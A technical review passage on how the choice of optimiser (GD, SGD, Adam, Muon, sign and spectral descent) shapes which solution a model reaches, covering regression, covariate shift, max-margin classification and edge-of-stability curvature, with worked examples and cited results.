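
### Which test inputs arrive

In the two-example case, the eigenvalues are 4 and 1. If both optimisers stop when the squared errors on the two training examples sum to 0.04, then 4e₁² + e₂² = 0.04. An error entirely along (1, 0) then has length 0.1, and one entirely along (0, 1) has length 0.2. The error's length approaches 0.1 for SGD with the moderate schedule and 0.2 for GD.

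Let t₁ and t₂ be the mean squares of the test inputs along the two axes, and suppose the two coordinates are uncorrelated. The squared test error is then t₁e₁² + t₂e₂².

| Test inputs | t₁, t₂ | SGD, error (0.1, 0) | GD, error (0, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 1, 1 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Only along (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Only along (0, 1) | 0, 1 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Distributed like the training data | 4, 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

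Which model is better depends on the test inputs. SGD has a quarter of GD's error on evenly spread inputs, but only GD has zero error on inputs along (1, 0). On inputs distributed like the training data, their errors are equal, because the test error is then the training loss.

In general, each unit of training loss from error along eigenvector i adds tᵢ/γᵢ units of test loss. This ratio compares how much the test inputs vary in that direction with how much the training inputs did. In the example, SGD does better when t₁/t₂ is less than 4, the value of γ₁/γ₂ in the training data. A developer who tested both models on inputs that vary as the training inputs did would see no difference between them. The difference would appear only when the mix of inputs changed.

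In Wu and colleagues' theorem, the training and test inputs come from the same evenly spread population, and the eigenvalues differ only because a small sample covers the directions unevenly. With enough examples to cover every direction many times, the eigenvalues would be nearly equal and γ₁/γₙ would approach 1. For a large dataset, a difference between the optimisers would therefore last only if the population were itself uneven and the test inputs were uneven in some other way.

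### Kernel regression

Kernel regression extends the argument to functions that are not linear in the input. Its prediction at a new input x is the weighted sum f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢK(xᵢ, x), where K(xᵢ, x) measures how similar x is to the training input xᵢ and the coefficients αᵢ are the weights.

An eigenvector of the kernel matrix K is a pattern of answers across the training set. Suppose two training inputs each have similarity 1 to themselves and 0.6 to each other. The pattern (1, 1), in which both inputs get the same answer, has eigenvalue 1.6. The pattern (1, −1), in which they get opposite answers, has eigenvalue 0.4. For the loss ‖y − f‖²/(2n), each GD step on the feature weights multiplies the output error along a pattern with eigenvalue γ by 1 − ηγ/n. With η/n = 0.5, this factor is 0.2 for (1, 1) and 0.8 for (1, −1). Ten steps cut the error along (1, 1) by a factor of about ten million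 but leave 11% of the error along (1, −1).

Small steps therefore fit large-eigenvalue functions first. With common smooth kernels, these functions change slowly between similar inputs, so GD is slowest to learn to treat two similar inputs differently. If a model should help with one request and refuse another that closely resembles it, most of the error that remains after stopping early is in distinguishing the two. The difference in speed is larger when GD trains the coefficients α directly, as Luo and colleagues do, because the factor is then 1 − ηγ²/n and the rates in this example differ sixteenfold instead of fourfold.

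Luo and colleagues prove a counterpart of Theorem 4 for this model. At equal training loss, the error of SGD with the moderate schedule is close to the minimum, and GD's exceeds it by nearly γ₁/γₙ, now with the eigenvalues of K. They measure error by the squared norm of f − f\*, the difference between the fitted and true functions, in the function space that belongs to the kernel. For a linear kernel this is the squared length of the weight error, which again amounts to assuming evenly spread test inputs. It is not the average error on inputs from the training distribution, though it does limit the error on every single input:

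|f(x) − f\*(x)| ≤ ‖f − f\*‖ √K(x, x).

A smaller norm thus gives a better worst-case guarantee, but GD could still have lower error on the inputs a particular application receives.

In the simulation, the answer for each input was the sum of the sines of its 100 coordinates plus a little noise. SGD had a lower prediction error than GD on new inputs, even though GD reached a lower training loss. The result fits the theorem, but the test set had only five points.

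Luo and colleagues also trained a six-layer residual network on 1,500 images from FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, and tested it on 10,000 others. They ran each method for 20,000 steps with 20 random seeds. These are the averages of their published results:

| Method | Step size | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 25 | 0.2, then 0.02 | 83.2% |
| SGD, batches of 25 | 0.02 | 81.9% |
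| GD | 0.2, then 0.02 | 81.4% |
| GD | 0.02 | 79.5% |

SGD with the moderate schedule beat each of the other three on every seed. When Luo and colleagues tried eight starting step sizes from 0.001 to 1, the best GD run was still worse than the best SGD run. But directional bias explains this pattern poorly. In linear regression, small-step SGD and GD leave their error along the same direction, so they should do about equally well. In this experiment, SGD led GD by 2.3 points with small steps and only 1.7 points with the moderate schedule, so something else probably produces much of its advantage. The runs also stopped after a fixed number of steps rather than at a matched loss, so part of the gap may reflect how far each method had trained.

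### Changed test distributions after training has finished

Error can also remain because the training data are limited. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) derive the average error of a finished kernel regression when the test inputs come from a different distribution from the training inputs. Their result applies to the final fit, so it is the same for every optimiser that reaches that fit.

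They describe the true function as a sum of eigenfunctions φᵢ with coefficients aᵢ. Eigenfunctions are the counterparts of eigenvectors for the whole training distribution instead of one sample. After P training examples, the average fit still lacks

rᵢ = aᵢ κ/(Pρᵢ + κ)

of component i, where ρᵢ is the eigenvalue of φᵢ and κ is a threshold shared by all the components. Large-eigenvalue functions therefore need fewer examples, just as they need fewer small GD steps. The error of the average fit on the test distribution is

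Σᵢⱼ rᵢ Oᵢⱼ rⱼ, where Oᵢⱼ is the mean of φᵢ(x)φⱼ(x) over the test inputs.

(A further term covers label noise and variation from one training set to another.) Canatar and colleagues call O the overlap matrix. It is the identity when the training and test distributions match. Otherwise, it weights each piece of remaining error by how much that piece affects predictions on the test inputs, as t₁ and t₂ did in the two-direction example.

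A change in the test distribution can lower the error or raise it. Canatar and colleagues trained on a uniform sample from 1,000 handwritten 8s and 9s, then used their formula to search for test distributions that changed only how often each of those images appeared. One search found a distribution that lowered the error below its value for matched training and test distributions, and another found one that raised it. Kernel regression and neural networks with 2,000 hidden units per layer followed the predicted curves for all three test distributions.

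Directions missing from the training data are a harder problem. In a linear example, the true rule depends on 60 directions, but the last 20 contribute little. If the training inputs vary in only the first 40, some error remains however many such inputs are added. With fewer than 60 examples, however, this narrower training set gives a lower test error than one covering all 60 directions, because the model has fewer weights to learn from the same number of examples.

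These formulas come from the replica method of statistical physics, which is not fully rigorous, but they matched the experiments closely. They describe neural networks only when training is close to kernel regression. Using them to choose training data requires knowing the test distribution in advance, which developers rarely do.

### Pretraining on one distribution, testing on another

*The Power and Limitation of Pretraining-Finetuning for Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) includes the step size directly in its analysis. It shares four authors with *Direction Matters*. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the rule linking inputs to answers does not. The model trains by SGD on source data, and may then train on a smaller amount of target data, seeing each example once. It is then tested on the target distribution.

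Let S and T be the covariance matrices of the source and target inputs, which measure how strongly the inputs vary in each direction. Ignoring the randomness of individual steps, each pretraining step multiplies the remaining error e by I − ηS, and each fine-tuning step multiplies it by I − ηT. The target error is ½eᵀTe. If S and T share their eigenvectors, a direction in which the source inputs hardly vary keeps almost all of its error through pretraining. This leftover error adds little to the target error unless the target inputs vary strongly in that direction, in which case it can add a lot.

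In an extreme example, two true weights equal 1 and the rest equal 0. Source inputs have variance ε² along the first direction and 1 along the second, for some small ε. Target inputs have variance 1 along the first direction and √ε along the second and many other directions. The table gives the number of examples needed for a target error below ε, ignoring constant factors.

| Training data | Examples needed | With ε = 10⁻⁶ |
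|---|---|---|
| Target only | ε^(−1.5) | 10⁹ |
| Source only | ε⁻² | 10¹² |
| Source, then target | ε⁻¹ log(1/ε) source and ε⁻¹ log²(1/ε) target | 2 × 10⁸ in total |

Pretraining alone is slow because the source data contain almost no information about the first weight, and training on target data alone is slow because label noise enters along many weak directions. Combining the two works when pretraining learns the second weight with a large step size and fine-tuning then learns the first with a step size of about ε, which is small enough to keep out most of the noise.

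The effect was less drastic in simulations with 200 dimensions. Wu and colleagues gave the source and target inputs similar lists of variances, then reversed the order of the source's largest 5, 10 or 20 variances. With 5 reversed, pretraining alone matched a model trained on target data. With 10, it fell behind, but a little fine-tuning closed the gap. With 20, fine-tuning needed nearly as much target data as training from scratch. They tuned the step sizes for each case, so these results do not show how much worse the methods would do with a poor step size.

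The theorems for this setting require steps small enough that no direction overshoots, so they don't cover the moderately large steps that bias SGD towards large-eigenvalue directions. No theorem described here combines that bias with covariate shift.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift*, ask which algorithm has the lowest worst-case target error for given S and T. They prove a lower bound on this error and construct an estimator that attains the best possible rate. The estimator is a linear transformation of the best estimator for the source distribution, and a convex program can compute the transformation from S and T. Shrinking a weight towards zero reduces the effect of noise but leaves part of the true weight unlearned, and the transformation balances these two errors.

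A simplified case shows why the best estimator can depend on the target distribution even when the training data are the same. Suppose S and T share their eigenvectors, the true weights have total length at most 1, and noise is the only source of random error. If the estimator multiplies its estimated weight by a in a direction with target variance t, the worst-case error from the unlearned part is t(1 − a)². To keep this error at most c² in every direction while adding as little error from noise as possible, the estimator should set a to 1 − c/√t, or to zero if t is below c². It therefore shrinks the weights least in directions with high target variance and ignores directions where the variance is below c².

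Liu and colleagues study ordinary SGD, which has no information about T. They treat the accumulated effect of its steps as a transformation of the same general kind and ask when it is close to the ideal one. They give sufficient conditions for SGD with momentum to be near-optimal, which include cases where no input is more than a fixed number of times as likely in the target as in the source. They also prove that momentum reduces the target error in some cases. Their results support SGD as a reasonable default under moderate shifts, but not as the best method for every shift.

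### Preconditioners that change the finished model

GD and SGD differ on new inputs only while some training loss remains. A preconditioner, a matrix P that multiplies the gradient at every step, can produce a difference that persists at zero loss. *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?* (Amari, Ba and colleagues, 2020) works out its effect on overparameterised linear regression. Starting from zero, preconditioned GD converges to the exact fit with the smallest wᵀP⁻¹w. When P is the identity, this is the usual minimum-norm solution.

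They focus on natural gradient descent, which here uses the inverse of the population covariance of the inputs. In the earlier example, the single training input is (1, 2) with answer 1. If inputs in general have variance 1 along the first axis and 4 along the second, the inverse covariance P has 1 and 1/4 on its diagonal. GD ends at (0.2, 0.4) and natural gradient descent at (0.5, 0.25). Both fit the training example exactly, but their errors on new inputs from this population depend on the true weights.

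| True weights | GD's mean squared error | Natural gradient's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), along the weakly varying axis | 1.28 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0.5), along the strongly varying axis | 0.08 | 0.5 |

Amari and colleagues find that, on noiseless data, GD has lower error than natural gradient descent when the true weights are of similar size in all directions, and higher error when the weights are concentrated in the directions where the inputs vary least. The best preconditioner for noiseless data matches the covariance of the true weights, which nobody knows before training. With noisy labels, natural gradient descent's preconditioner gives the least error from noise of those they consider. Early stopping can reverse this advantage, because error from noise grows during training and stopping early can help GD more.

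These differences depend on information from outside the training set. If a developer estimates the covariance from the training inputs alone, the updates stay in the span of those inputs, and training reaches the same solution as GD by a different path. Amari and colleagues saw a similar effect in small neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They estimated the preconditioner from up to 100,000 unlabelled images, and the test error moved towards GD's as they used fewer. They compared the networks once the training error had fallen below 0.2% of its starting value, so differences in how well they fit the training data are unlikely to explain the gap. Adding label noise made both methods worse, but GD deteriorated faster.

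Their theory covers only preconditioners that stay fixed during training, or that keep the updates in the span of the training inputs. It therefore does not apply to Adam, whose rescaling changes throughout the run.

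## Theorems on classification: different optimisers, different classifiers

Theorists know more about which solutions Adam and Muon approach in classification than in regression. A linear classifier computes a score w·x for an input x and predicts the class from the score's sign. The training data are separable if some w gives every example the correct sign, as is usual when a model has at least as many parameters as examples. On separable data, different optimisers can approach different classifiers, and the difference persists as the training loss approaches zero.

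### Why only the direction of the weights matters

Classifiers are usually trained on the logistic loss. For an input x with label y, which is +1 or −1, the loss is log(1 + e^(−z)), where z = y(w·x) is the signed score and w is the weight vector. A positive z means a correct answer. The loss is 0.313 at z = 1, 0.127 at z = 2 and 0.000045 at z = 10, but it never reaches zero. Once w classifies every example correctly, doubling w doubles every signed score and lowers the loss. So no finite w minimises the loss, and training makes the weights grow without limit.

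Doubling the weights does not change the sign of any score, so the classifier depends only on the direction of w. As in regression, GD leaves the part of the starting weights that is perpendicular to the training inputs unchanged. But here the weights keep growing, so that part becomes a vanishing fraction of them, and the starting point does not affect the classifier in the limit.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the direction of GD's weight vector w converges to that of the Euclidean max-margin classifier from any starting point, provided the step size is small enough. The margin of w is its smallest signed score on the training examples divided by the length of w. When every example is on the correct side of the boundary, the margin is the distance from the boundary to the closest example. The max-margin classifier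 maximises this margin. Equivalently, it is the shortest w that gives every example a signed score of at least 1.

The shape of the loss explains this result. When an example's signed score z is large, the slope of the logistic loss is about −e^(−z), so each GD update is a sum of the training examples weighted by about e^(−z). An example with a score of 5 counts about 150 times as much as one with a score of 10. If w doubles in length, the scores become 10 and 20, and the ratio grows to about 22,000. Eventually almost the whole update comes from the examples closest to the boundary, called support vectors. The direction of w becomes a sum of support vectors with non-negative coefficients, and only the max-margin classifier has this form.

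### A logarithmic rate

GD approaches this direction very slowly. Soudry and colleagues show that after t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the max-margin solution and ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The loss falls as 1/t, but the error in the direction falls only as 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss a thousandfold and merely halves the error in the direction.

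Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 using SGD with momentum. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003 and the validation error from 9.1% to 8.9%, but the validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18. The theory predicts this when some validation examples stay misclassified, because the loss on a misclassified example grows with the weights. A rising validation loss therefore does not show that a classifier is giving worse answers, and comparing optimisers by validation loss can be misleading.

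### A margin for each norm

GD takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for a given Euclidean length. Measuring length in another norm changes which step that is. If length means the largest absolute entry of the step, the best step changes every weight by the maximum amount allowed, as sign descent does. If length means the largest singular value of a matrix step, the best step sets every singular value to the maximum allowed, as spectral gradient descent does.

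Gunasekar and colleagues proved that steepest descent in any norm maximises the margin measured in that norm. Their theorem assumes bounded steps and the exponential loss e^(−z), which nearly equals the logistic loss when scores are large. The main idea is easiest to see for a method that starts at zero and takes steps of norm η. Let γ be the largest possible margin in the chosen norm, S the sum of the step sizes so far, and L the average loss over n examples.

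1. Some direction of norm 1 raises every signed score by at least γ per unit of movement. The steepest step lowers the loss at least as fast, so log L falls by about γη or more at each step.
2. After steps of total length S, L is therefore at most about e^(−γS).
3. No single example can have a loss above nL, so the smallest signed score is at least about γS − log n.
4. The norm of w is at most S, because w is a sum of steps with that total length.

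Dividing the smallest score by the norm gives a margin of at least about γ − (log n)/S, which approaches γ as S grows. The approximation in the first step has an error of order η², which becomes negligible if the steps shrink while their sum keeps growing.

Two later papers cover the optimisers that developers use for large models. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) proves that Adam without its small constant ε maximises the same margin as sign descent. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) proves that spectral gradient descent, and Muon with an exact decomposition, maximise the margin in the spectral norm.

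| Optimiser, using the full training set | Norm in which it maximises the margin |
|---|---|
| GD | Euclidean norm, called the Frobenius norm for matrices |
| Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the steepest slope | Sum of the absolute values of the entries |
| Sign descent, and Adam with ε = 0 | Largest absolute value of any entry |
| Spectral gradient descent, and Muon with an exact decomposition | Spectral norm, the largest singular value |

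No such rule holds for the squared loss. Gunasekar and colleagues ran steepest descent in an unusual norm on a regression problem with two examples. The end point varied with the step size, and even tiny steps did not lead to the exact fit that is smallest in that norm. Classification has exceptions too, such as AdaGrad, which divides each slope by the square root of a running total of squared slopes. They proved that this total stays finite, so the start and the step size can permanently affect AdaGrad's direction.

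### One training matrix, two answers

Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, give an example with a single training input, the matrix diag(2, 1). The model has a 2×2 weight matrix W, and the score is the sum of the products of matching entries, here 2W₁₁ + W₂₂. Suppose the label is +1. GD approaches the direction of diag(2, 1)/5, the matrix with the smallest Frobenius norm that gives the training input a score of 1. Spectral gradient descent approaches the direction of I/3, which has the smallest spectral norm among matrices that give this score.

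| Rule | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm | Score on diag(2, 1) | Score on diag(−1, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD: diag(2, 1)/5 | 0.447 | 0.400 | 1 | −0.10 |
| Spectral: I/3 | 0.471 | 0.333 | 1 | +0.17 |

The two classifiers give opposite answers on the unseen input diag(−1, 1.5) from the first step onwards. With one training example, the gradient is always a negative multiple of diag(2, 1), so GD starting from zero only adds multiples of that matrix. Spectral gradient descent replaces the singular values 2 and 1 with 1 and 1, so it only adds multiples of I.

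Training to a lower loss makes the disagreement larger. When both models give the training example a score of 10, each has a training loss of 0.000045. Their scores on the unseen input are then −1 and +1.67, which correspond to probabilities of 27% and 84% that the label is positive.

The angle between the two rules is about 18 degrees, so they give different answers on about 10% of inputs whose entries are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. A developer who tested both models on a few such inputs could easily miss the difference.

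Sign descent also reaches I/3 in this example, because the gradient's only non-zero entries are its singular values. All three methods reach different weights when the training matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). GD's weights are proportional to the matrix itself, spectral gradient descent's to the identity, and sign descent's to a matrix of ones.

### Adam with its small constant

Zhang and colleagues assume that Adam uses the full training set, that its step size shrinks over time and that no entry of the first gradient is zero. Under these conditions, Adam approaches its classifier much faster than GD approaches its own. If the step size falls as 1/√t, the bound on Adam's margin error falls as t^(−1/4). Going from a thousand steps to a million then reduces the bound by a factor of 5.6, while GD's error halves.

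In practice, Adam's denominator includes ε, usually 10⁻⁸. As the loss approaches zero, the gradients shrink until they are much smaller than ε. The denominator is then almost constant, so Adam takes nearly the same steps as GD with step size η/ε. Earlier work had proved that Adam with a positive ε converges to the same classifier as GD for this reason. Zhang and colleagues set ε to zero because practitioners rarely train long enough to reach this stage.

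*On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) works out how long the change takes. When the step size falls as 1/√t, Adam's updates start to resemble GD's after a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε)², which is about 340 for ε = 10⁻⁸. The classifier still has nearly the largest max-norm margin at that point. Getting measurably closer to GD's classifier takes a number of steps that grows as a power of 1/ε, but the paper does not determine the exact power. If the step size falls as 1/t, that number grows exponentially in 1/ε.

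The classifier lags far behind the updates because the first stage leaves weights with a norm of about log(1/ε), and turning them in a new direction requires a movement of similar size. Once the updates resemble GD's, the total movement grows only with the logarithm of the summed step sizes. For a run of ordinary length, the max-norm result therefore describes Adam better than its eventual limit does. Fan and Szepesvári add that this late change in direction can improve or worsen the model's answers on new inputs, depending on the data, even though the model already classifies every training example correctly.

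### Muon as implemented

Wu, Mansouri and Zhu proved that Muon as developers run it also ends at GD's classifier, not at the spectral one. Practical Muon divides the gradient matrix G by ‖G‖ + ε, where ‖G‖ is the Frobenius norm and ε is 10⁻⁷ by default. It then applies the polynomial

p(s) = 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

five times to each singular value s. This brings singular values of ordinary size to somewhere near 1. When G is much smaller than ε, however, the division leaves singular values close to zero, where p(s) is almost exactly 3.4445s. Five applications then multiply them by 3.4445⁵, or about 485, and preserve their ratios. The update becomes about 485G/ε, which is a GD step with a step size of 485η/ε.

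The proof compares such a run with GD. Each Muon update differs from the corresponding GD step by an amount of order ‖G‖², and these differences have a finite sum. Muon's weights therefore stay within a fixed distance of GD's while both grow as log t, so their directions converge to the same limit.

The step sizes that the theorem allows are very small in the case of the logistic loss. Without momentum, it requires

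η ≤ 4ε/(485R²),

where R is the largest Frobenius norm of any training input. With the default ε and R = 1, the step size has to be below about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. With the default momentum of 0.95, a further condition pushes the limit below 10⁻²⁰. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu use 0.05 in their own experiments with a constant step size.

This restriction probably comes from the method of proof. For the exponential loss without momentum, the corresponding condition does not involve ε, and it allows steps up to about 0.0002 if R is 1 and the largest margin is 0.1. The exponential and logistic losses are nearly the same when scores are large, but the proof for the logistic loss uses its maximum curvature, which is far larger than its curvature late in training.

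The time the change takes is a more serious limitation. In the diag(2, 1) example, while the gradient is much larger than ε, five applications of the polynomial turn the two singular values into about 0.69 and 1.11. The weights then grow along diag(0.69, 1.11), which is even further from GD's rule than the identity matrix I is. For each unit of score on the training input, this rule scores +0.39 on diag(−1, 1.5). GD-like steps begin only once the gradient norm is below 10⁻⁷, and they must then outweigh all the earlier growth. A rough calculation that treats the two stages as separate suggests that the answer changes only once the training loss is below 10⁻³⁵, which would take more than 10²⁵ steps at a step size of 0.05.

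The experiments show the turn because they use a much larger ε. With ε = 0.001, a step size of 0.05 and the exponential loss, the ratio W₁₁/W₂₂ moved towards GD's value of 2 over 500,000 steps. The turn began sooner with larger ε. As with Adam, Muon's updates came to match the gradient's direction long before its weights approached GD's classifier, in tests on five artificial datasets of twelve 4×4 matrices.

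Practical Muon departs from the spectral rule even when ε is zero. In the example, its weights keep a ratio of about 0.62 for the whole run, compared with 2 for GD and 1 for the spectral rule. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu recover the largest spectral margin by applying the polynomial 1.5s − 0.5s³ more times per step as training continues. Their schedule has 35 applications at step 1,000 and 69 at step 1,000,000, so it would require far more computation than the usual five. They study only linear models and full-batch training, and do not establish whether large networks ever enter the GD-like stage.

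### Mini-batches can remove the guarantee

SGD with sufficiently small steps approaches the same max-margin classifier as GD. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (Li, Tang and Zou, 2026) shows that sign descent and spectral gradient descent are less robust to mini-batching. When these methods are used without momentum, the paper's guarantee that they classify even the training data correctly requires every batch to be the full training set.

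Their counterexample uses two examples, which we can take to be (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1) after multiplying each input by its label. The weights (1, 1) classify both correctly. With a batch size of one, sign descent moves along (1, −1) for the first example and along (−1, 1) for the second. Starting from zero, the weights therefore remain a multiple of (1, −1), and no such multiple classifies both examples correctly. Full-batch sign descent adds the examples before taking signs. The sum is (0.5, 0.5), so the first step is along (1, 1) and gives weights that classify both correctly.

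Momentum helps because it averages the gradients of several batches before the optimiser takes signs or equalises singular values. If an epoch has m batches and the momentum constant is β, Li and colleagues guarantee a margin that falls short of the largest possible one, γ, by at most

2(1 − β)m(m² − 1)R,

where R now limits the sum of the absolute values of each input's entries. This guarantee is loose. With ten batches the shortfall is 1,980(1 − β)R, and since γ is at most 2R, the bound is useful only if β is above about 0.999. In a test with 200 examples in ten batches, β = 0.99 was already enough to bring SGD with normalised steps to the max-margin classifier, while β = 0.5 helped only partly. Variance reduction, which corrects each batch gradient using a full gradient computed once per epoch, restores the exact full-batch result for any batch size, but the guaranteed rate is slower.

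With a batch size of one and no momentum, spectral gradient descent becomes SGD with every step scaled to the same length when the inputs are vectors, not matrices like diag(2, 1), and the weight matrix has one row for each class. The gradient on a single example is then a column vector times a row vector, which has only one non-zero singular value, so making the singular values equal merely rescales it. Li and colleagues followed such runs on an artificial dataset in which each input lies along an axis belonging to its class. The final direction depended on how many examples each class had, but not on the lengths of the inputs. With full-batch training on the same data, the direction depends on the examples that are hardest to separate, however rare they are.

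Batch size and momentum therefore help determine the final classifier for these optimisers, but not for GD or SGD. A comparison between Muon and SGD that also changes the batch size would mix the effect of the optimiser with that of the batch size.

### When the spectral classifier does better or worse

A classifier with the largest margin in some norm is not necessarily better on new inputs. In *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent*, Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi (2026) constructed data on which either GD or spectral gradient descent can do better, depending on how the features that the model uses to memorise individual examples are arranged.

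Each input is a matrix yS + Z, where y is the true label, S is a signal shared by all the inputs and Z is a feature specific to that input. Some training labels are wrong, and the model can fit them only by memorising the Z of each mislabelled example. Braun and colleagues call Z a shortcut, but the shortcuts that experimenters plant in networks' training data are shared by many examples. Each Z has the form λuvᵀ, where λ is its strength and u and v are unit vectors. The vector u is random, while v is the same for every input in the collapsed arrangement and random in the dispersed one. Braun and colleagues compare the inputs to images that each have one altered pixel, which is always in the same column in the collapsed arrangement and can be anywhere in the dispersed one.

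Their simulation used 100 training examples, each with a 45% chance of being mislabelled. The signal had a single singular value of 1, and the shortcuts had strength 125 and pointed in random directions in a space of 100,000 dimensions. They ran both optimisers on the exponential loss for 300,000 steps, with a step size of 0.005(1 + k)^(−0.1) at step k. Both fitted every training label after the first step. They compared collapsed and dispersed shortcuts, changing nothing else. With collapsed shortcuts, spectral gradient descent classified new inputs almost perfectly and GD did little better than guessing. With dispersed shortcuts, GD did substantially better than spectral gradient descent.

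Singular values explain much of this reversal. Any weighted sum of collapsed shortcuts has only one non-zero singular value. Spectral gradient descent gives that value the same size as the signal, even though the shortcuts are 125 times as strong, while GD keeps the imbalance. A sum of 100 dispersed shortcuts typically has 100 non-zero singular values, and spectral gradient descent raises each to the size of a full step. Dispersed shortcuts harm GD less because they hardly affect new inputs. The overlap between a new shortcut and a memorised one is typically about 0.003 of its maximum in the collapsed case, where they share v, and about 0.00001 in the dispersed case.

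Braun and colleagues' theorems predict the reversal when λ² is much larger than the number of examples and much smaller than the number of dimensions, for a signal with a Frobenius norm of 1. The simulation has a λ² of 15,625, with 100 examples and 100,000 dimensions. This prediction does not follow from the spectral-margin theorem alone, because several classifiers can tie for the largest spectral margin. To identify the direction that the optimiser selects, Braun and colleagues tracked how the loss weights the training examples over time.

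Stopping early can matter more than the choice of optimiser. With dispersed shortcuts, a single step of spectral gradient descent can fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and still classify new inputs better than the classifier that long training approaches. At the first step, all examples have equal weight and most are correctly labelled, so the signal remains in the gradient, and spectral gradient descent scales it up to full size. As training continues, the mislabelled examples gain weight until the two groups balance. The signal then almost cancels out of the gradient, and later steps move the classifier's signal component up and down with little net effect.

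Under the simulation's settings, the leading term of Braun and colleagues' formula gives the signal a share of about 0.003 in the final direction, compared with 1 after the first step. The memorised shortcuts keep a share of 1 throughout. The signal's remaining share comes from slight overlaps between random shortcuts. When the researchers made the shortcuts exactly perpendicular, the signal disappeared from the final direction and spectral gradient descent did little better than guessing. A developer who looked only at training accuracy would see no difference between the model after one step and after 300,000.

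The case for stopping early is weaker when the shortcuts are collapsed. In that case, the theorem guarantees that one step fits all the training labels only if λ exceeds 2s√n, where s is the sum of the signal's singular values and n is the number of examples. For shortcuts that strong, the bound on the error after one step has the same form as the error after long training, so the theorem does not show that a one-step model that fits the training labels does better than a model trained for longer.

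## Curvature measurements in neural networks

The directional results for linear regression assume that the Hessian stays constant during training, but a neural network's Hessian depends on the current parameters. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained an image classifier with nearly infinitesimal steps and saw the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian rise from 6.3 to 2,227.6. A network also has many minima, so nobody can compute the remaining error during a run without knowing where the run will end. The regression theorems therefore do not apply directly, so researchers have had to look for the effect in other measurements.

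### Measuring direction by the gradient

Wu and colleagues, who proved the regression theorems on GD and SGD, replaced the remaining error with the gradient g. Their relative Rayleigh quotient is

gᵀHg / (‖g‖² ‖H‖),

where H is the Hessian at the current parameters and ‖H‖ is its largest eigenvalue in absolute value. Dividing by ‖H‖ makes it possible to compare points where the loss has very different curvature. The quotient is 1 when the gradient lies along the steepest direction and near 0 when it lies along flat ones.

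Suppose the Hessian has eigenvalues 4 and 1 and the remaining error is (0.1, 0.2). The gradient is then (0.4, 0.2), and the quotient is 0.68/(0.2 × 4) = 0.85. Using the error instead of the gradient in the same formula gives 0.4. Each component of the gradient is the matching component of the error multiplied by its eigenvalue, so the gradient overweights the steep directions, and more so as the eigenvalues become more unequal.

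Wu and colleagues applied this measure to a five-layer convolutional network. They trained it on 2,000 FashionMNIST images and tested it on 60,000 others, with ten random seeds. The small-step runs used a step size of 0.001 for 10,000 iterations. The moderate schedule used 0.01 for the first 2,500 iterations and 0.001 for the rest. SGD with the moderate schedule had larger relative Rayleigh quotients than GD and SGD with small steps, in line with the regression theorems. It also had the highest average test accuracy:

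| Method | Mean test accuracy | Range over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, moderate schedule | 82.5% | 81.4–83.4% |
| SGD, small steps | 81.8% | 81.4–82.3% |
| GD, small steps | 81.6% | 81.3–82.2% |
| GD, moderate schedule | 81.5% | 78.4–82.6% |

SGD with the moderate schedule was the best of the four on eight of the ten seeds. Paired t-tests of its advantage over each of the others gave p-values of 0.012 or less. None of six step sizes from 0.001 to 0.16 brought GD up to SGD's accuracy, and GD did best at 0.01. The near tie between small-step SGD and small-step GD also fits the directional account better than the result in Luo and colleagues' experiment, where those two methods were 2.3 points apart.

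However, the experiment does not show that direction caused the difference in accuracy. Wu and colleagues changed the optimiser and the schedule, and both the quotient and the accuracy changed with them. They stopped every run after the same number of iterations, not at the same loss. They also used weight decay, an explicit penalty on large weights, so implicit bias was not the only influence on the final model. And the quotient describes the gradient, which can point in a very different direction from the remaining error.

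### The edge of stability

The step size η can also affect which minimum a network reaches. Cohen and colleagues call the largest eigenvalue of the training loss's Hessian the sharpness. On a quadratic loss, such as that of linear regression, GD diverges if the sharpness exceeds 2/η.

Cohen and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using GD with a step size η of 0.01. The sharpness rose steadily until it reached 2/η, or 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, and after about 215 steps the loss spiked. But training did not diverge. The sharpness stayed at or just above 200, and the loss kept falling over long periods despite short-term rises. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability, and they found it in fully connected and convolutional networks and in a transformer trained on text.

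One experiment tested whether the step size was holding the sharpness down by running GD at a step size of 2/200 until the sharpness reached its limit of 200, then cutting the step size to 2/300. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new limit of 300. Momentum raises the limit from 2/η to (2 + 2β)/η, where η is the step size and β is the momentum constant, so the usual β of 0.9 nearly doubles the limit.

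The stability limit on sharpness, 2/η, matters at practical step sizes. The classifier whose sharpness peaked at 2,227.6 under nearly infinitesimal steps would need a step size below 0.0009 to stay stable throughout, and at least 16,622 steps to finish training. With a step size of 0.16, which sets the limit at 12.5, it finished in 329 steps. GD with the larger step therefore had to settle in a much flatter region than the one the nearly infinitesimal steps passed through.

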